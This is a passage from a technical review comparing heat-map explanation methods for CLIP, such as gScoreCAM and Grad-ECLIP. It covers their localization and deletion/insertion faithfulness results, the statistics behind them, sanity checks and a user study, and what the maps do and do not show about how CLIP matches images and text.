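DecomCAM, by Yang and colleagues, combines the two approaches. It keeps the 100 channels with the largest average gradients, breaks their weighted activation maps into ten common patterns and weights the patterns by the scores of partly blurred images. Yang and colleagues report that it outperforms earlier methods, with 57.0% on ImageNet-v2 and 17.8% on COCO for RN50x4. They follow the gScoreCAM paper's test procedure but leave ScoreCAM and gScoreCAM out of their table. gScoreCAM's published results for the same encoder are higher, at 58.8% and 22.2%. The gap is wider with RN50x16, where DecomCAM scores 46.5% on ImageNet-v2 and 13.9% on COCO, while gScoreCAM scores 56.6%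 and 20.8%.

### Newer encoders

The evidence for encoders other than OpenAI's covers Grad-CAM but not gScoreCAM or Grad-ECLIP. *LeGrad* uses the 36,702 validation images of OpenImagesV7, which have 5,827 different labels. People marked individual points in these images as on or off the named object, and the overlap measure counts only those points instead of all pixels. The map's threshold is always 0.5.

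The supplement to *LeGrad* reports that Grad-CAM scored 8.7% and LeGrad 48.4% on a ViT-B/16 that other developers trained on the public LAION dataset. The fixed threshold favours broad maps, so the gap probably exaggerates how often Grad-CAM highlights the wrong place. But Grad-CAM also had an advantage, because the researchers tried several layers and kept the best one, the eighth of twelve. Chen and Zhao and their colleagues took their activation maps from the second-to-last block, and their Grad-CAM results for ViTs might have been better with an earlier layer.

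SigLIP is a later image-text model whose ViT ends in attention pooling with a learned query instead of a class token. On SigLIP-B/16, Grad-CAM scored 7.0%, HilaCAM 1.9% and LeGrad 25.4%. All the methods highlighted the same background areas whatever the text was, so the researchers made a second map for the empty phrase "a photo of" and set the first map to zero wherever the second exceeded 0.8. Even with this correction, LeGrad scored only about half as high as on the CLIP-type model, so good results on one encoder may not carry over to another.

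MedCLIP-SAM used gScoreCAM to find tumours with BiomedCLIP. Its successor, MedCLIP-SAMv2, uses M2IB instead, according to *If you can describe it, they can see it* (2024). The change doesn't show that M2IB locates objects better in general. On ImageNet-S, M2IB was far behind Grad-ECLIP on every measure.

### gScoreCAM against Grad-ECLIP

Khan and Lee report gScoreCAM only in the box test on COCO and Grad-ECLIP only in the segmentation test on ImageNet-S, so their paper doesn't compare the two directly. They call TCLIP's pointing score of 77.5% the new state of the art, but their table for that measure omits Grad-ECLIP, which scores 89.0% in Zhao and colleagues' paper.

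gScoreCAM and Grad-ECLIP can still be compared indirectly through methods that appear in both kinds of test, the most useful of which is HilaCAM. On ViT-B/32, gScoreCAM's boxes are no better than HilaCAM's on any of the three datasets. On ViT-B/16, Grad-ECLIP has nearly twice HilaCAM's pointing score and three times its mask overlap. If HilaCAM performs similarly on both encoders, Grad-ECLIP should locate objects better than gScoreCAM in a ViT.

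TCLIP allows a second indirect comparison of gScoreCAM and Grad-ECLIP, but the result is less clear. On COCO, TCLIP beats gScoreCAM by 6.3 points with ViT-B/32. On ImageNet-S, it scores lower than Grad-ECLIP on pointing and on energy (44.5% against 60.0%) but higher on mask overlap (38.2% against 28.7%). The ImageNet-S comparison also mixes encoders, because Khan and Lee ran TCLIP on ViT-B/32, while their figures for the other methods match those that Zhao and colleagues measured on ViT-B/16.

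On the ResNets, gScoreCAM would probably draw better boxes than Grad-ECLIP. Grad-ECLIP has no localization scores on these models, but its map should be blank wherever Grad-CAM's is, so it should also work less well on large objects, as Grad-CAM does. The highest point of its map might still fall on the object more reliably than gScoreCAM's, given how well Grad-CAM did in the pointing game on RN50.

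## Do the maps show what the CLIP score depends on?

A heat map can highlight the named object without showing what the score depends on. Suppose a photograph of a boat scores 0.30 for "boat". Painting the boat grey lowers the score to 0.28, but painting the water grey lowers it to 0.20, so the score depends mainly on the water. Localization tests would still favour a map that marks only the boat over one that marks the water, even though the water map describes the model better.

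Zhao and colleagues raise this problem with CLIPSurgery and MaskCLIP, which can find the object by comparing the text with features that CLIP doesn't necessarily use. They also say that their own localization results don't measure faithfulness, so they measured it by changing the images and observing how CLIP responded.

### Deletion and insertion

Deletion removes an image's pixels in order of their map values, and insertion adds them to an empty image in the same order. Both take 100 steps, each covering 0.5% of the pixels. In the ImageNet test, CLIP chooses among the names of the 1,000 classes after every step, and the result is the average accuracy over the steps. If a map ranks the important pixels first, accuracy falls quickly during deletion and rises quickly during insertion. The table gives the results for ViT-B/16 on 50,000 images, with the true class as the text for each map. Rollout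 combines the attention maps of all layers and, like raw attention, ignores the text.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.137 |
| CLIPSurgery | 0.312 | 0.383 | 0.070 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.285 | 0.334 | 0.049 |
| GAME (HilaCAM) | 0.336 | 0.361 | 0.025 |
| M2IB | 0.363 | 0.335 | −0.028 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 | −0.074 |
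| Rollout | 0.408 | 0.280 | −0.128 |
| Raw attention | 0.383 | 0.249 | −0.134 |

On average, the deletion images keep three quarters of their pixels, while the insertion images show only one quarter. CLIP still does better on the insertion images when Grad-ECLIP ranks the pixels, so the highest-ranked pixels contain much of what CLIP needs to recognize the class. Zhao and colleagues don't report results for a random pixel order, so it is unclear whether Grad-CAM's ranking is better than chance.

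Grad-ECLIP and CLIPSurgery are nearly tied on insertion, but CLIPSurgery does worse on deletion. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to CLIPSurgery's map having nearly equal values across the object, which makes the order in which those pixels are deleted almost arbitrary.

When CLIP misclassifies an image, making the map for the true class gives the method information that CLIP doesn't have. Zhao and colleagues therefore also made maps for the class CLIP predicted. With these maps, Grad-ECLIP's difference fell from 0.137 to 0.113 and CLIPSurgery's from 0.070 to 0.051. Grad-ECLIP still had the largest difference, although CLIPSurgery scored slightly higher on insertion (0.373 against 0.367).

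These results measure accuracy, while the maps explain the CLIP score of a single text. If some pixels raise the scores of all 1,000 classes equally, removing them lowers every score but doesn't change which class scores highest. A map that correctly marks these pixels as important therefore does worse on this test.

### Searching for images and captions

Zhao and colleagues repeated the test on COCO with whole captions as the texts. The table shows how often the right image or caption ranked first, averaged over the steps.

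| Method | Finding the image: deletion | Finding the image: insertion | Finding the caption: deletion | Finding the caption: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.125 | 0.158 | 0.155 | 0.206 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.132 | 0.142 | 0.152 | 0.189 |
| GAME (HilaCAM) | 0.171 | 0.154 | 0.198 | 0.210 |
| CLIPSurgery | 0.179 | 0.142 | 0.238 | 0.177 |
| Raw attention | 0.171 | 0.125 | 0.192 | 0.154 |
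| Grad-CAM | 0.172 | 0.103 | 0.216 | 0.115 |

Grad-ECLIP again has the best overall results, although MaskCLIP and GAME are slightly ahead in one column each. CLIPSurgery was second on ImageNet but falls behind MaskCLIP and GAME here, so the ranking depends on the task. Grad-CAM does worse than raw attention in every column, even though raw attention gives the same map for every caption. (The published table also lists the differences between insertion and deletion, but two of its column headings are swapped.)

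When CLIP searched for images, Grad-ECLIP's word maps scored 0.100 on deletion and 0.129 on insertion, compared with 0.108 and 0.115 for GAME, the next best method.

### What the significance tests compare

Zhao and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for most of Grad-ECLIP's leads on the image maps. Their t-tests compare the two best methods at each of the curve's 100 steps, so each pair comes from a step rather than an image. Neighbouring steps differ by 0.5% of the pixels, so their accuracies are far from independent. Halving the step size would double the number of pairs without adding any images. The p-values therefore can't show whether a lead would hold for other images.

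This matters little on ImageNet, where 50,000 images give each accuracy a standard error of at most about 0.2 percentage points and Grad-ECLIP leads MaskCLIP on deletion by 3.9 points. On COCO, the lead is only 0.7 points when CLIP searches for images, and a paired test comparing the two methods on each image would be more informative. The tests of the word maps have just five pairs.

### Images unlike the training data

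The altered images in these tests, like gScoreCAM's masked images, differ from CLIP's training data, so accuracy may fall for reasons other than the missing content. Removing the same number of pixels for every method makes the comparison fairer, but the removed regions still have different shapes.

If a map fits a dog exactly, deletion leaves a dog-shaped hole, and CLIP may still recognize the dog from its outline. Insertion produces a dog-shaped patch, and that outline may also help CLIP recognize the dog. An exact fit could therefore make a map score worse on deletion and better on insertion. This might contribute to CLIPSurgery's uneven results, but nobody seems to have tested it.

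What replaces the pixels may matter too, and could be one reason why Cui and Fan disagree with Zhao and colleagues about the spatial weight. Repeating the test with grey, blurred and random replacements would show which differences between methods depend on the replacement used.

### Tests by other groups

The supplement to *LeGrad* tests Grad-CAM by removing parts of ImageNet images, starting with either the most or the least important. When the most important parts were removed first, the average accuracy of a ViT-B/16 trained on LAION was 22.9% for Grad-CAM and 14.0% for LeGrad (lower is better). When the least important parts were removed first, it was 45.3% for Grad-CAM and 52.3% for LeGrad (higher is better).

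On SigLIP, Grad-CAM located objects better than HilaCAM but was less faithful in a removal test. When the researchers removed the most important parts first, accuracy fell to 33.5% with Grad-CAM's maps and 21.2% with HilaCAM's, and lower accuracy means a more faithful map. Rollout, which ignores the text, was also more faithful than Grad-CAM by this measure, at 25.7%. The localization test used a fixed threshold, which may have disadvantaged HilaCAM, whereas the removal test depends only on the order of the values.

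The method in *Less is More* (2025) searches for a small set of image regions that explains a prediction. In one example, both this method and Grad-ECLIP correctly located a horse chestnut seed, but CLIP was more confident when given the regions from the search. A map can therefore mark the right object without marking the pixels most useful to CLIP. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) also compares its method with Grad-ECLIP on CLIP, using deletion and insertion curves that run from 0 to 100% of the input instead of stopping halfway.

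gScoreCAM seems to have no published deletion or insertion results. Chen and colleagues tested only its localization. The closest evidence is for ScoreCAM on ordinary classifiers. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that ScoreCAM was more faithful than most class activation methods, but that the results of these methods varied between networks and settings.

Insertion would probably suit gScoreCAM better than deletion, because gScoreCAM uses masks to test whether a part of the image is enough for a high score, not how much the score would fall without that part.

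### Randomizing the model's weights

Another way to test a method is to change the model and keep the image. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) compares the maps before and after replacing a network's trained weights with random numbers. A second test compares maps from a network trained on the correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. If the map barely changes in either test, it can't show what the network learned.

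Grad-CAM passed both tests on image classifiers, while Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the two that failed as essentially edge detectors. Their maps trace the outlines in a photograph and can look convincing even when the network's weights are random. The textbook treats the test as a necessary condition, so passing it doesn't prove that a map is right.

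The test also works on transformers. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomized a transformer one layer at a time, starting with the deepest, and measured the correlation between each new map and the original. The correlations were low, which suggests that the paper's maps depend on the trained weights.

No one seems to have published such a test of Grad-CAM, gScoreCAM or Grad-ECLIP on CLIP. *LeGrad* includes a "sanity check" of Grad-CAM, but it runs an ordinary classifier on pictures of artificial birds and leaves the weights unchanged.

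The formulas help identify which parts of CLIP to randomize. Randomizing the text encoder would show how much of a map comes from the image alone. gScoreCAM's weights are always positive, so even with a meaningless text embedding, its map would mark places where the chosen channels are active. The test would show how much of gScoreCAM's accuracy comes from this channel activity and how much from the match with the text.

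Grad-ECLIP's spatial weight would also stay the same, but its channel weights would change, which could make the sums at some positions negative and remove those positions from the map. A Grad-ECLIP map should therefore change more than a gScoreCAM map, unless the spatial weight has already removed most of the background.

### Do the maps help people predict CLIP?

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether Grad-ECLIP's maps help people understand CLIP. They showed 34 people images with two captions each and asked which caption CLIP would give the higher score. Each person judged five images without maps and then five others with maps. Before each set, they saw a few examples with CLIP's scores, and the examples before the second set also included maps.

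People chose correctly 67.6% of the time without maps and 80.0% with them, or 3.4 and 4.0 correct answers out of five. Guessing would give 50%. Zhao and colleagues report a significant improvement, with t(33) = 1.904 and p = 0.032. This p-value comes from a one-sided test, which counts only improvements as evidence of an effect. A two-sided test gives about 0.065, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

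The condition with maps always came second. Zhao and colleagues chose this order so that the maps wouldn't influence the first set of answers, but practice may therefore explain part of the gain. By the second set, people had answered five questions and seen more examples of CLIP's scores. Zhao and colleagues varied which images appeared in which set, so differences in image difficulty are unlikely to explain the gain.

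A second group that judged both sets without maps would show the effect of practice. A third group could see maps from Grad-CAM or CLIPSurgery to test whether Grad-ECLIP's maps help more than others, which the study doesn't show. With only ten images, it is also uncertain how far the result would generalize.

### Conclusions about CLIP

Zhao and colleagues used Grad-ECLIP to study CLIP itself, on the grounds that it did best in the faithfulness tests. But a method can outperform the others and still produce maps too inaccurate to support some conclusions. They acknowledge that no method is perfectly faithful and that they have few examples. The main conclusions from both gScoreCAM and Grad-ECLIP can be checked without heat maps.

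CLIP classifies a picture of an apple labelled "iPod" as an iPod. Chen and colleagues found that gScoreCAM marked different parts of the picture for "Granny Smith" and "iPod". They concluded that CLIP can tell the apple from the "iPod" label, and that it misclassifies the picture only because the picture contains several objects and CLIP has to choose one class.

The maps are not enough to support this claim. The picture contains no iPod, so a map for "iPod" that marks the label also fits the opposite reading, that CLIP treats the written word as the object. When gScoreCAM makes its map for "Granny Smith", a mask that shows the apple can hide the label. CLIP may then recognize the apple in the masked image even if the label interferes in the full image.

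The probabilities alone don't show whether the label lowered the CLIP score for "Granny Smith", raised the score for "iPod", or did both. The probability of "Granny Smith" fell to 0.1% with the label, and that of "iPod" was only 0.4% without it. If the program multiplied the cosines by 100, the difference between the two scores shifted by about 0.12.

A direct check would compare CLIP's separate scores for each text across the plain apple, the apple with a blank label and the apple with the "iPod" label. If the "Granny Smith" score stayed nearly the same, CLIP would still match the apple to that text as before, and the label would only have made another text score higher. If the "Granny Smith" score were lower with the "iPod" label than with the blank one, having to choose one text couldn't be the whole explanation.

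Zhao and colleagues conclude that CLIP matches phrases largely word by word, based on the similarity between phrase maps and sums of word maps on 60 COCO images. But using the larger of the two word values at each position, instead of their sum, lowered the similarity by only 0.013 for matching adjective-noun phrases and 0.007 for matching verb-noun phrases. The experiment therefore doesn't clearly favour the sum over the maximum.

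Grad-ECLIP should also produce high similarities because it uses the same spatial weight for every text and its maps have no negative values. Zhao and colleagues don't report the similarity between maps for unrelated texts, which would give a baseline.

They did compare the CLIP scores directly. Adding a matching word to a base word, as in "young horse", usually raised the score, and words with higher scores tended to give phrases with higher scores ($R^2$ = 0.61). This relation was weak ($R^2$ = 0.11) for words that didn't match the image, such as "white" for a picture without a white horse. The scores therefore support the conclusion better for matching words than for mismatched ones.

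Without maps, one could measure how close the text embedding of "young horse" is to the sum of the embeddings for "young" and "horse". One could also compare CLIP's scores for "a red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere" on pictures that fit only one of them. If CLIP only adds up the words, the two scores should be nearly equal.

**Colours, sizes and positions.** Zhao and colleagues tested Grad-ECLIP on 50 scenes from CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated images of simple shapes. They compared its maps for words such as "red" and "small" with the outlines of the matching objects.

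| Measure | Colour | Shape | Material | Size | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.665 | 0.596 | 0.577 | 0.465 | 0.276 |
| Correlation | 0.042 | 0.022 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.011 |

They inferred that CLIP encodes colour well, shape and material less well, and size and position poorly. In another test, adding "left" to "sphere" didn't change how well the map fitted the object.

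The correlations are close to zero even for colour, and they are hard to reconcile with the cosine similarities. A correlation of 0.042 and a cosine similarity of 0.665 can occur together only if the matching objects cover at least about 44% of the image. Objects of one colour in a CLEVR scene normally cover much less, so Zhao and colleagues may have calculated one of the measures in an unusual way.

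Cosine similarity also tends to be higher when the matching objects cover more of the image, so small objects tend to score lower regardless of what CLIP has learned about size. For positions, the map itself may be misleading, because Grad-ECLIP uses only the last attention layer. CLIP could have combined information about left and right in earlier layers without marking the left object.

CLEVR scenes make a direct check easy, because a program can generate two scenes that differ in a single property. CLIP would score both against a text that fits only one of them, such as "a red sphere to the left of a cube". If the matching scene scored higher nearly every time when the scenes differed in colour, but only about half the time when they differed in position, this would show without any maps that the score reliably distinguishes colours but not positions.

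**Concrete and abstract words.** Zhao and colleagues also averaged Grad-ECLIP's importance values for each of the 1,000 most frequent words in COCO captions. Words that people had rated as more concrete tended to get higher values ($r^2$ = 0.32). They saw no obvious relation between these values and how often a word appears in OpenWebText, a public text collection they used because OpenAI hasn't released CLIP's training data. To check these results without maps, one could replace one word of a caption at a time with a neutral word and measure how far the CLIP score falls.
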